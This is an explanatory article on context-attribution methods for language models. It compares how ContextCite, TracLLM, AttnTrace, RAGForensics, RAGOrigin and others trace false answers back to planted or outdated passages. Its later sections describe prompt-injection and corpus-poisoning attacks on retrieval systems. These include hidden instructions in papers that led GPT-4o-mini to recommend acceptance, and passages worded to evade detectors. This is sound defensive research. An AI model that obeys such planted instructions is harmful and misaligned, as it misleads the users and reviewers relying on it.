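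None of the four methods labels a passage as already known or new, so Trinh and colleagues added rules that turn scores into labels. For ContextCite and TracLLM, let $r$ be a passage's score divided by the highest score in the same context, with negative scores set to zero. Let $p$ measure, from 0 to 1, how well the model recovers the answer without any context. The rule labels a passage as new if $r$ is positive and

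$$r \ge p\,(1-r), \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad r \ge \frac{p}{1+p}$$

For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as new if it has at least an average share of the positive scores.

Guessing would score 0.5, and the best result, TokenShapley's on Llama 3 8B, was 0.52. Curves showing the results at every threshold were equally close to chance, so a better threshold would not have helped.

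Part of the difficulty is that the rule for ContextCite and TracLLM discards the absolute size of the scores. Suppose that in case 3 the old policy page has an effect of 0.02 and another page has an effect of 0.005. Their values of $r$ are 1 and 0.25, and with $p = 0.9$ the threshold is 0.47. The rule labels the old policy page as new, even though the model barely used it.

The test also requires something that deletion scores are not meant to measure. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B could answer 96.8% of the questions without any passages, so it rarely needed either the passages it had seen in training or the ones it hadn't. Accurate deletion scores would then be low for both kinds and could not be used to tell them apart. The result is a good reason not to infer from a score where the knowledge came from, but the scores may still have correctly measured the effect of deleting each passage.

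### Measures that repeat the method

Trinh and colleagues also argue that the two standard measures, the top-$k$ drop and the LDS, favour methods that share their assumptions. The top-1 drop matches the way leave-one-out computes its scores, and the LDS matches the random deletions that ContextCite uses.

Their results mostly fit this argument. They tested the four methods on all 15 combinations of five datasets and three models. ContextCite had the highest LDS in all 15, and AttriBoT had the largest top-1 drop in 12. The table covers two of the datasets.

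| Model and dataset | Top-1 drop: ContextCite | Top-1 drop: AttriBoT | LDS: ContextCite | LDS: AttriBoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TyDi QA | 64.23 | 38.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 41.66 | 23.29 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, TyDi QA | 61.66 | 99.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 45.20 | 92.24 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B, TyDi QA | 40.89 | 41.05 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B, HotpotQA | 26.51 | 27.02 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

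AttriBoT's LDS is close to ContextCite's on both Qwen models, although ContextCite makes random deletions and AttriBoT doesn't. TokenShapley, which deletes nothing, does much worse, with an LDS between 0.11 and 0.58. But on TyDi QA with Qwen3-8B, it beat ContextCite on top-5 drop, a deletion measure, by 140.27 to 120.02.

How much the circularity matters depends on the claim being made. If text contributes to an answer when deleting it makes the answer less likely, a deletion measure tests the right thing. ContextCite could still do badly on that test, because it must predict the effects of new deletions from a limited number of earlier ones. But deletion measures can't show that this definition of contribution is right, or whether ContextCite is better than a method designed to measure something else. Liu and colleagues' evaluation of AttriBoT is open to the same objection, since they grade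 every method by its agreement with leave-one-out.

Neither measure is very informative about case 3. The LDS is undefined, and every method gets a top-$k$ drop of zero, so such questions lower every method's average by the same proportion. The two measures also ranked the methods similarly in the experiment by Trinh and colleagues, so agreement between them adds little independent evidence.

### Why AttriBoT can lose on the top-1 drop

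No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, but AttriBoT only approximates it, and ContextCite scored higher than AttriBoT on three datasets with Llama 3 8B. On TyDi QA, ContextCite averaged 64.23 and AttriBoT averaged 38.94. Exact leave-one-out would have averaged at least 64.23, so AttriBoT reached at most 61% of the best possible result.

The loss comes from AttriBoT's shortcuts, one of which is to compute the scores with a smaller model. Suppose the small model learned the 90-day rule in training and the large one did not. Deleting the old policy page then has no effect in the small model, so AttriBoT may rank some other page first. Deleting that other page in the large model gives a drop of zero, whereas deleting the policy page would have given a drop of 2.20.

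AttriBoT can also discard whole paragraphs before it scores their sentences. A paragraph might contain both the old rule, which makes the false answer more likely, and a note that the rule has expired, which makes it less likely. Deleting the paragraph removes both, and the two effects may cancel out. AttriBoT then drops the paragraph, including the sentence with the largest effect in the whole context. It scores the remaining sentences in a shortened context, where their effects may differ from those in the full context.

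These shortcuts explain how AttriBoT can lose, but not why it lost on Llama 3 8B and won by a wide margin on Qwen3-8B. Because results differ this much between models, a ranking of methods on one model does not reliably predict their ranking on another.

### Predicting the source from hidden states

One can also try to identify the source of an answer without deleting text, by using a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's hidden states, the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer train probes to predict whether an answer came from the context or from the model's weights.

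The probe's training data must include answers whose source is certain. The researchers picked out names in Wikipedia passages and used three different prompts to test whether a model could supply each name without the passage. If any prompt succeeded, they treated the name as known and removed it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If all three failed, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. They removed a different name from those passages so that the probe could not rely on detecting a gap in the text. The model then completed a sentence such as "The composer is called", and the researchers recorded its hidden states.

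The main probe applies logistic regression, a linear classifier, to a weighted average of the layers. Using only the first token of the answer, it reached an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Classifiers that saw only the passage's text reached about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording reveals some of the labels but not most.

The probe also reached an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.99 on other datasets. However, the SQuAD questions came with a passage and the WebQuestions ones did not, so a probe could get nearly all of them right just by detecting whether there was a passage. Brink and colleagues therefore paired questions that a model could already answer with unrelated passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights. When the unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's exact words, the probe's performance fell to 0.724. A more complex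 probe fell to 0.541, close to guessing.

The earlier finding that models drew on the context 87.1% of the time when they could use either source also comes from this probe. These answers have no independent labels, so the figure is only as reliable as the probe. This situation matters most in case 3, where the page and the weights contain the same rule. The researchers did test the probe on cases where the two sources disagree, so the answer shows which one the model used, and F1 was 0.77 to 0.81.

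A probe doesn't rely on deleting passages, so repeated passages don't mask each other's influence. With five copies of the old rule, it could correctly classify the answer as coming from the context even when ContextCite gives every copy a weight of zero, but it doesn't identify the passage. Each model also needs its own probe, and Brink and colleagues report problems with text that has no clear name to focus on. They excluded numbers and dates when choosing names for training, so it is uncertain how well the probe would work on an answer like "90 days".

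### Asking again with no context

A simpler check is to ask the question again without any passages, which is the empty-context run suggested earlier for TracLLM and ContextCite. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a version of this check in *Parameters vs. Context* to prepare training data. They ask a model the question on its own and compare its reply with the correct answer. They label an example "internal" if the model's knowledge supports the correct answer but the retrieved context is unreliable, "external" if only the context supports it, and "both" if both do. They discard examples where neither does.

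An investigator would instead compare the new reply with the false answer. If the false answer stays likely, the model could probably have given it without the old policy page, but if it doesn't, repetition may be hiding the page's effect. Brink and colleagues used three prompts because a single reply can miss information stored in the model.

Even if the check shows that a model can give the false answer without the passages, the model may still have relied on them when they were there, because context can suppress what it learned in training. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examines questions that models had answered correctly without retrieval. On these questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 51.2 percentage points with noisy search results and by 41.6 points even with perfect retrieval. Some of the answers scored as wrong may have been right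 but worded differently, since the study required an exact match.

Irrelevant text can have the same effect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which six models did not give the answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases when the prompt contained a passage, even an irrelevant one. By contrast, Brink and colleagues' probe attributed 92% of answers to the weights when the passage was unrelated. The two studies used different models and prompts, and an answer can also come from the weights yet differ from the one the model gives without a passage.

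The empty-context check can mislead when unrelated passages suppress an answer the model already held. Suppose the false answer has probability 0.9 with an empty context, 0.3 with 19 unrelated pages, and 0.9 when the old policy page is added to them. Deleting that page from the full context would lower the probability by 0.6, so leave-one-out would correctly give it a high score, even though the empty-context result suggests that the model didn't need it. Replacing the retrieved passages with unrelated ones of similar length is therefore a useful second check.

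If the false answer is still likely with unrelated passages, the investigator can apply the test from *Cited but Unused* and change "90" to "60" throughout the retrieved passages. But the edited passages then contradict what the model learned, and a model may treat such passages differently from ones that agree with what it learned.

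## Which method finds a planted passage

The top-$k$ drop and the LDS don't show whether a high-scoring passage is the one an investigator should be looking for. Experimenters can create cases where they know the right answer by planting the culprit themselves. The experiment usually goes like this:

1. Choose a question, a context and a false answer.
2. Add one or more passages that should lead the model to that answer.
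3. Run the model and keep the cases in which it gives the false answer.
4. Score all passages for that answer and count how many of the planted ones rank at the top.

Some planted passages instruct the model to give a certain answer, while others state a falsehood as fact, much as the shop's old refund policy does.

### Precision, recall and top-1 accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the highest-scored passage is a planted one. It suits experiments with a single planted passage. When there are several, researchers take the $K$ highest-scored passages and compute precision and recall. If $G$ is the set of planted passages and $P$ is the set that the method returns, then

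$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Suppose someone plants three copies of the 90-day rule among 20 passages, and a method returns five passages, two of which are copies. Its precision is 2/5, or 0.40, and its recall is 2/3, or 0.67.

The highest possible precision and recall depend on $K$. With one planted passage and $K = 5$, precision can't exceed 0.20, because at least four of the five returned passages weren't planted. With ten planted passages and $K = 5$, recall can't exceed 0.50. A low score may therefore result from the choice of $K$ rather than a weakness in the method.

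### One planted sentence in an article

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Wikipedia articles with a single planted text and counted how often it ranked that text first or in the top three.

| Model | What the planted text was meant to do | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Change the answer in various ways | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Make the model refuse to summarise the article | 22 | 85% | 85% |
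| Llama-3-8B | Make the model follow an inserted instruction | 91 | 98.8% | 100% |

The main text of the paper gives a higher figure than two of these rows. It claims that ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time for both kinds of text in the experiment. The first row covers one kind, and the other two rows cover the second. The claim appears next to the same table in both the September 2024 preprint and the final NeurIPS version. It holds for the second kind if one pools the 113 cases, since ContextCite succeeded in about 96% of them, but it doesn't hold for the first.

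The sets are also so small that chance could affect the results a lot. A method that ranks the planted text first in 18 of 20 cases could have a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The 85% in the second row doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 22, since 19 would be 86%. Only the Llama-3-8B result, 90 of 91, is precise enough to distinguish a very good method from a fairly good one.

The experiment also tested only ContextCite, so it doesn't show whether another method, such as leave-one-out, would have done as well. Leave-one-out should also do well with a single planted sentence, because deleting that sentence leaves no copy behind.

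### Two instructive misses

One of ContextCite's misses came from a planted sentence that changed only a small part of the answer. The article was about Yukio Akakariyama, a Japanese pool player who won a world championship in 9-ball, and the planted sentence was an instruction to mention 10-ball. Phi-3-mini's answer described him as a renowned professional player, particularly famous for his achievements in 10-ball. ContextCite ranked the planted sentence in the top three but not first.

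Most of that reply came from the genuine article, so it was reasonable for the genuine sentences to rank highest. Suppose that deleting the planted sentence lowers the probability of "10" from 0.9 to 0.1, which lowers the log-probability of the whole answer by 2.20. If deleting a sentence about his career makes ten other words slightly less likely, by 0.3 each on the log scale, it lowers the total by 3.0, so that sentence ranks higher. An investigator who knows which words are false can avoid this by scoring only those words, which would remove most of the career sentence's score but very little of the planted sentence's.

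Wang and colleagues ran a similar test of TracLLM, using false answers that differed from the true ones by a single word or number, such as "ATS-5" instead of "ATS-6". In ten such cases, all five passages that TracLLM returned were planted. TracLLM can therefore find planted passages even when the false answer closely resembles the true one. However, these answers were short, so the false part made up much of the text that TracLLM scored. The test didn't cover long answers with one false detail.

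ContextCite's other instructive miss involved an article about Tupper Lake, New York. The planted text was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise the article, and the model did refuse. ContextCite traced the refusal to a genuine sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire outside the United Nations. When the researchers removed the planted text, the model still refused.

ContextCite was probably right in this case, and the answer key was wrong. The experiment counts a planted text as the cause whenever the intended answer appears, even though something else may have caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also describe misses where the planted text only partly worked. In one, Phi-3-mini wrote a short program for summarising the article instead of summarising it or refusing.

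### Ten methods on the same questions

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison for TracLLM, and later extended it for AttnTrace. It covers two situations.

In the first, the context is a long document. The researchers used 100 documents from each of three datasets: MuSiQue (questions that require combining several Wikipedia paragraphs), NarrativeQA (stories) and QMSum (meeting transcripts). They inserted an instruction to give a false answer into each document at five random places, then split the document into 100-word passages.

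In the second, the researchers added five false passages per question to a large collection, then retrieved 50 passages from it as the context. They used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Each false passage was generally enough by itself to produce the false answer.

Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, and every method returned five passages. The table gives precision and recall for the long documents. It gives only precision for the retrieved passages, because recall was the same to within 0.01. The last column shows the range of average running times over the six datasets.

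| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1–11 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 19–464 |
| Citations by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 1–3 |
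| Shapley values, 5 or 10 orderings | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 108–1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 102–648 |
| Average attention | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1–3 |
| AT2 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1–4 |
| Single-passage score | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2–5 |
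| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 96–645 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 6–44 |

On Natural Questions, for example, TracLLM found 89% of the planted passages and AttnTrace found 96%.

Recall is lower on long documents mostly because the method returns fewer passages than were planted. When an inserted instruction spans two 100-word passages, the researchers count both as planted, and the ratio of precision to recall implies about six planted passages per document. A method that returns five passages can find at most five of those six, a recall of 0.83, so AttnTrace's 0.81 on MuSiQue is close to the maximum.

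The AttnTrace paper doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, because the same group at Pennsylvania State University wrote both. The rows the papers share agree almost completely, even to a tenth of a second in running time, so Wang and colleagues presumably reused their earlier measurements and added the three attention methods. They also developed the two methods at the bottom of the table, so they had a reason to design a test on which those methods do well.

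The results extend to other models. On MuSiQue with three planted instructions, TracLLM's recall ranged from 0.82 to 0.90 across six models. AttnTrace's ranged from 0.87 to 0.93 across twelve, and was 0.92 for answers from GPT-5. In tests on a healthcare agent's stored memory, where three of the 50 retrieved entries were planted, TracLLM found 98–100% of the planted entries.

### Repetition decides most of the ranking

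Every question in this comparison has five planted passages that lead to the same answer, as in case 1 of the refund example with $m = 5$. The methods rank largely in the order expected from that case.

Leave-one-out does badly because deleting one planted passage leaves the other four. It still beats random choice, probably because the planted passages aren't perfect substitutes for each other. Random choice among the 50 retrieved passages would have a precision of 0.10. The gradient norm has the same weakness, and on five of the six datasets it is barely better than random choice.

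The single-passage score does well because copies don't affect it. On long documents it matches TracLLM to within 0.01 and takes about a hundredth of the time. From these results alone, one could reasonably conclude that TracLLM's search is unnecessary.

For Shapley values and ContextCite, the ranking depends on how many model runs each method gets. Wang and colleagues chose the numbers so that both would cost about as much as TracLLM. That left Shapley estimation with only five orderings on long documents and ten on retrieved passages. With 20 orderings, its precision changed as follows:

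| Dataset | Fewer orderings | 20 orderings | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| QMSum | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Natural Questions | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| MS MARCO | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Each of five copies has a 67% chance of getting any credit with five orderings and a 99% chance with 20, and the results on long documents are close to these figures. The low scores in the main comparison therefore come from too few samples and aren't evidence against the Shapley value as a definition. But 20 orderings took 28 to 71 minutes per answer on these documents. On retrieved passages, precision stayed well below 99% even with 20 orderings, so something other than sampling must limit it there.

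ContextCite has a similar problem. Only one in 32 random halves of the context lacks all five copies, so 500 deletions produce about 16 informative contexts, or about 8 if there are six planted passages. In a smaller test on ten MuSiQue documents, ContextCite remained behind TracLLM when both had more computing time. The number of copies also explains why ContextCite did so much better in its own experiment, where it had to find one planted sentence. Half of the random contexts lacked that sentence, so every deletion provided information about it. The two results are compatible, and they show that a detection rate means little unless the number of planted copies is also reported.

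Much of AttnTrace's lead over average attention may come from its random subsets. It is less certain why AttnTrace beats the deletion methods on retrieved passages. Wang and colleagues suspect that an answer's probability also depends on irrelevant factors such as context length, which would add noise to any score based on deletions.

### Fewer planted passages, and passages that combine

A gap between TracLLM and the single-passage score appears when the comparison is repeated with fewer planted passages. The table shows recall, averaged over the three datasets in each situation.

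| Planted per question | Long documents: single-passage | Long documents: TracLLM | Retrieved passages: single-passage | Retrieved passages: TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

TracLLM's lead grows to between 9 and 14 percentage points when there is only one planted passage. Leave-one-out, one of the three scores TracLLM combines, becomes useful again when the planted passage has no copies. TracLLM's precision on retrieved passages was 0.18 in this setting, close to the maximum possible 0.20.

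The difference is far larger when two planted passages produce the answer only together, as in case 2. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this test because they considered Llama-3.1-8B less able to combine two texts. They had no probabilities from GPT-4o-mini, so they measured how much the wording of a new answer overlapped with the original. The single-passage score found 14% of the planted instructions and 36% of the planted falsehoods, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%. In a later comparison under the same settings, AttnTrace found 98% of the instructions, taking 21 seconds per answer to TracLLM's 389, and 99% of the falsehoods, taking 9 seconds to TracLLM's 150.

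An investigator usually doesn't know which pattern produced a false answer. The single-passage score is a sensible first test because it takes only a few seconds. If no passage scores clearly above the empty context, the next step should be a method that also handles combinations of passages.

A single planted text may be the most common case outside experiments. The newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers to obtain favourable reviews from language models. Wang and colleagues gave an online paper containing such an instruction to GPT-4o-mini for review, and it strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace split the 18,350-word paper into 100-word pieces and ranked the piece with the hidden instruction first, in 36 seconds. This is only one example, but Wang and colleagues did not prepare the document themselves.

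### Whether the planted passage caused the answer

The Tupper Lake article shows that a model sometimes gives the intended answer for another reason. Runs without planted text give an estimate of how often this happens. Wang and colleagues recorded how often the false answer appeared with no planted passages, with three, and after deleting the five passages TracLLM ranked highest.

| Dataset | Nothing planted | Three planted | After deleting five passages |
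|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0% | 77% | 3% |
| NarrativeQA | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| QMSum | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 17% | 68% | 19% |
| MS MARCO | 9% | 39% | 16% |

On long documents, the false answer never appeared without planted text, so the planted instructions almost certainly caused it. On HotpotQA, it appeared without planted text in 17% of cases, so the model might have given the false answer anyway in up to a quarter of the 68% of cases counted as successes. That share is up to 23% on MS MARCO and 10% on Natural Questions.

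A question that produces the false answer even without planted text resembles case 3, or a context in which a genuine passage misleads the model. An accurate causal score for the planted passages would then be low, and the experiment would count that as a miss. A short false answer can also match by accident, because the test only checks whether it occurs somewhere in the model's output. This may partly explain why Shapley values stay below 0.90 on retrieved passages even with 20 orderings. Experimenters could avoid the problem by first asking each question without planted text and discarding any that already produce the false answer.

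The last column is a separate test because it doesn't rely on the label "planted". After the deletion, the false answer was about as rare on five of the datasets as it had been with nothing planted. On MS MARCO, it still appeared in 16% of cases, compared with 9% with nothing planted, so TracLLM missed some of the cause there. AttnTrace did slightly better on Natural Questions, where deleting the five passages it picked reduced the false answer from 49% to 4% of cases for the same type of planted text.

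### Knowing how many passages to look for

In the main comparison, each method returns five passages, and about five are planted. In a real investigation, the number of planted passages is unknown and often zero, but each method would still return five. None of the results above measures how often a method would wrongly flag passages in a context that nobody tampered with.

When more than $K$ passages may have caused the answer, Wang and colleagues delete the passages TracLLM finds and rerun it until the answer changes. With ten planted instructions per document, this procedure had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80, and the share of cases with the false answer fell from 79% to 1%. But the stopping rule works only if the answer depends on the context. If the model had learned the 90-day rule in training, the answer would never change, and the procedure would continue until it had deleted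 everything.

For planted instructions, one can also pass the highest-ranked passages to a detector, a separate classifier that decides whether a text contains such an instruction. Wang and colleagues tried this on MuSiQue with two existing detectors. One of them, DataSentinel, was trained on short texts and flagged every long context, including the clean ones. Given only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged at most 6% of the clean contexts but missed up to 21% of the planted instructions, depending on their type. The other, AttentionTracker, missed up to 64% of planted instructions when given full contexts and at most 21% when given only the top three passages. Unlike a ranking alone, the combination can report that a context is clean. It would not help with planted falsehoods, because they contain no instruction to detect.

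### Strong effects and conspicuous text

Planted passages are easier to find than most causes of false answers, because the experiments include only those that worked. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made about 1,000 attempts to get Phi-3-mini to refuse and kept only the 22 that succeeded. Wang and colleagues likewise define their task as tracing successful attacks. On long documents, the planted instructions raised the rate of the false answer from 0% to between 77% and 96%. An outdated page that raises the probability of a false answer from 0.5 to 0.7 has a much smaller effect, and these experiments don't show how well any method would distinguish that effect from noise.

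A planted passage also tends to contain the false answer word for word, so one can often find it without measuring any effect on the model. Wang and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to rank the passages in MuSiQue by similarity in meaning to the answer. Precision was 0.72 and recall was 0.61, about the same as for ContextCite with 500 deletions.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o the passages and the answer and asked which passages had led to that answer. Its precision for planted falsehoods was 0.88 on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, compared with 0.89 and 0.80 for TracLLM. GPT-4o had no access to the answering model's probabilities, so it could only judge which passages fitted the answer. Its precision was lower for planted instructions, at 0.63 to 0.83.

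The experiment therefore can't distinguish a method that measures causes from one that finds matching text, unless two passages produce the answer only in combination. But the two approaches differ in how easily an attacker can fool them. Whoever plants a passage can also word it to avoid detection. When Wang and colleagues tested this against GPT-4o's citations, precision on the three retrieval datasets fell from 0.77–0.88 to 0.37–0.55.

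## From the context to the whole document collection

Methods that score the passages in one context don't tell the shop what else to delete from its collection. Suppose the collection contains eight copies of the old 90-day rule, and the search returns five passages, all copies. The shop identifies and deletes all five. When the next customer asks the same question, the search returns the next most similar passages, including the other three copies, and the assistant gives the same false answer.

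Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the task for the whole collection $D$. Users have reported $n$ questions $q_i$ with false answers $t_i$, and $R(q, K, D)$ stands for the $K$ passages that the search returns. The aim is to find a set of passages $D_p$ whose deletion stops as many of the false answers as possible:

$$\min_{D_p} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\, \text{LLM}(R(q_i, K, D \setminus D_p), q_i) \text{ matches } t_i \,\big]$$

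Unlike in leave-one-out, the search runs again after the deletion, so other passages move up in the ranking. The formula has no penalty for deleting too much, so even emptying the collection would usually satisfy it. Tests therefore also count the genuine passages that a method wrongly flags.

Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, deliberately search only the passages that the system logged for the reported answer. They mask parts of a passage and run the model again to find the exact text responsible. They argue that deleting a whole passage also discards the genuine text around a false claim. If a fragment of the claim remains, it may affect answers again after someone re-indexes the collection or words the question differently. Their approach measures how text affects the answer, but it can't find copies that the system didn't retrieve.

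### RAGForensics: judging passages in rounds

Zhang, Liu and colleagues' method, RAGForensics, handles each reported question as follows:

1. Retrieve the $K$ passages most similar to the question, leaving out any already flagged.
2. Give a language model the question, the false answer and one passage at a time. Instruct it to judge whether the passage tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct.
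3. Flag every passage that gets a "yes" and count the others as genuine.
4. Repeat until there are $K$ genuine passages.

With eight copies and $K = 5$, the first round flags five copies. The second flags the other three and finds two genuine passages. The third returns those two plus three new ones, all genuine, and the procedure stops after judging 13 different passages. If the judgements are right, the next customer's context contains no copy of the old rule.

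The judging model reads the passages but doesn't measure their effect on the assistant. Like an entailment check, it would presumably clear the misread policy page, might clear both passages in case 2, and would flag an old policy page that the assistant didn't need in case 3.

The researchers tested three kinds of planted passage on three datasets, with 50 false answers for each combination. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also judged the passages. RAGForensics labelled 97.4–99.6% of the passages correctly, and it did about as well with 40 planted passages per question as with five. When the researchers instead asked the assistant to explain which passages it had used, they missed 17–33% of the planted falsehoods.

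In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-implemented RAGForensics with three small open models to compare it with their own method. RAGForensics detected planted passages for 85 to 99% of the affected questions and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. They didn't report how often it raised false alarms.

Deleting the flagged passages stopped the false answer in every case on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and in 88–94% of cases on HotpotQA. But the assistant gave the correct answer in only 40–84% of cases. The prompt told it to reply "I don't know" if it couldn't find the answer in the passages, which may explain many of the other cases. Zhang and colleagues then added a passage with the correct answer for each reported question and made sure the search returned it. This raised the share of correct answers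 to 96–100%, but someone has to know the correct answer first.

### How RAGOrigin selects candidates

RAGForensics relies on one model to judge each passage. A later paper by most of the same researchers, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), presents RAGOrigin, which replaces that judgement with numerical scores. RAGOrigin tests the collection in blocks to choose which passages to score.

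RAGOrigin ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into blocks of $K$ passages. It gives the assistant one block at a time as context, starting with the most similar passages, and a second language model decides whether each answer matches the false one. The search stops when half of the blocks tested so far do not lead to the false answer. Every passage in the tested blocks becomes a candidate.

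RAGOrigin tests at least two blocks because the first is normally the context that produced the reported answer. If 40 planted passages fill the first eight blocks of five, it needs eight more blocks without the false answer, for a total of 80 candidates. The genuine passages in those blocks serve as a comparison group for the scores.

In case 3, the model gives the false answer whatever the context contains, so every block fails the test. The procedure would then run through the entire collection unless someone had first checked whether the answer came from training.

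### Three scores and two groups

Each candidate passage $u$ gets three scores. $E$ is the retriever's encoder, $q$ the question and $r$ the false answer:

$$\text{similarity}(u) = \operatorname{sim}(E(q), E(u))$$

$$\text{relevance}(u) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_t \log p(q_t \mid u, q_{<t})$$

$$\text{effect}(u) = \frac{1}{|r|} \sum_t \log p(r_t \mid u, q, r_{<t})$$

The relevance score measures how well a language model predicts the words of the question when given the passage. The effect score is the single-passage score on the logarithmic scale, divided by the number of tokens. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model computes both by default, so RAGOrigin also works when the assistant's own model provides no probabilities.

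Because the three scores have different scales, RAGOrigin standardises each one by subtracting the mean over all candidates and dividing by the standard deviation, then averages the three results. It uses k-means clustering to split the candidates into two groups that are as compact as possible, and flags the group with the higher average.

The following pass uses invented numbers for a shop with three copies of the old rule and $K = 2$. The effect scores come from the refund example, where the six-word false answer has probability 0.9 or 0.1.

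| Passage | Block | Similarity | Relevance | Effect | Average after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, copy A | 1 | 0.90 | −1.0 | −0.02 | 1.17 |
| Old rule, copy B | 1 | 0.88 | −1.1 | −0.02 | 1.02 |
| Current policy, 30 days | 2 | 0.86 | −1.0 | −0.38 | 0.32 |
| Old rule, copy C | 2 | 0.84 | −1.2 | −0.02 | 0.79 |
| How to request a refund | 3 | 0.80 | −1.5 | −0.38 | −0.26 |
| Exchanges | 3 | 0.76 | −1.6 | −0.38 | −0.49 |
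| Delivery times | 4 | 0.70 | −2.2 | −0.38 | −1.13 |
| Gift cards | 4 | 0.66 | −2.4 | −0.38 | −1.42 |

Blocks 1 and 2 produce the false answer and blocks 3 and 4 don't, so the search stops after four blocks. Deleting only the two retrieved passages would leave copy C in the collection, and it would then enter the context along with the current policy. That context is block 2, which still produces the false answer.

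RAGOrigin finds copy C, but it also flags the current policy. The most compact split puts the four highest averages in one group and the other four in another. The current policy falls in the top group because its standardised similarity of 0.74 and relevance of 0.99 outweigh its effect of −0.77, which is as low as the gift-card page's. If the shop deleted every flagged page, it would lose its only correct one. The effect score alone would have separated the three copies from everything else.

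RAGOrigin would do better if someone had planted the three copies and worded them to match the question. If all three had similarities of 0.95 to 0.97 and a relevance of −0.3, the current policy's average would fall to about −0.1, and the split would exclude the policy.

### How well RAGOrigin finds planted passages

The main experiments use five question-answering datasets, with collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and nine kinds of planted passage. Five kinds lead the assistant to a particular false answer, and four make it refuse to answer. For each question, the researchers planted five passages and retrieved five. They collected 100 successful cases for each combination of kind and dataset. The table shows the results on Natural Questions. Accuracy is the share of passages that a method labelled correctly.

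| | Five kinds that give a false answer | Four kinds that force a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of RAGForensics | 0.97–0.98 | 0.29–0.45 |
| Accuracy of RAGOrigin | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Planted answer remains after deletion, RAGForensics | 0% | 68–93% |
| Planted answer remains after deletion, RAGOrigin | 0% | 0% |

The other datasets gave similar results. After RAGOrigin's deletions, the planted answer remained in at most 1% of cases for any kind and dataset. RAGOrigin missed almost none of the planted passages and wrongly flagged up to 3% of the genuine ones. If five of ten candidates are genuine, 3% means one wrongly deleted passage in about seven cases.

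RAGForensics failed on refusals because the judging model misread them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the model treated the planted refusal as a standard disclaimer, found nothing that would lead to a specific answer, and did not flag the passage. The earlier RAGForensics paper tested only passages that give a particular false answer, so its results didn't reveal this weakness.

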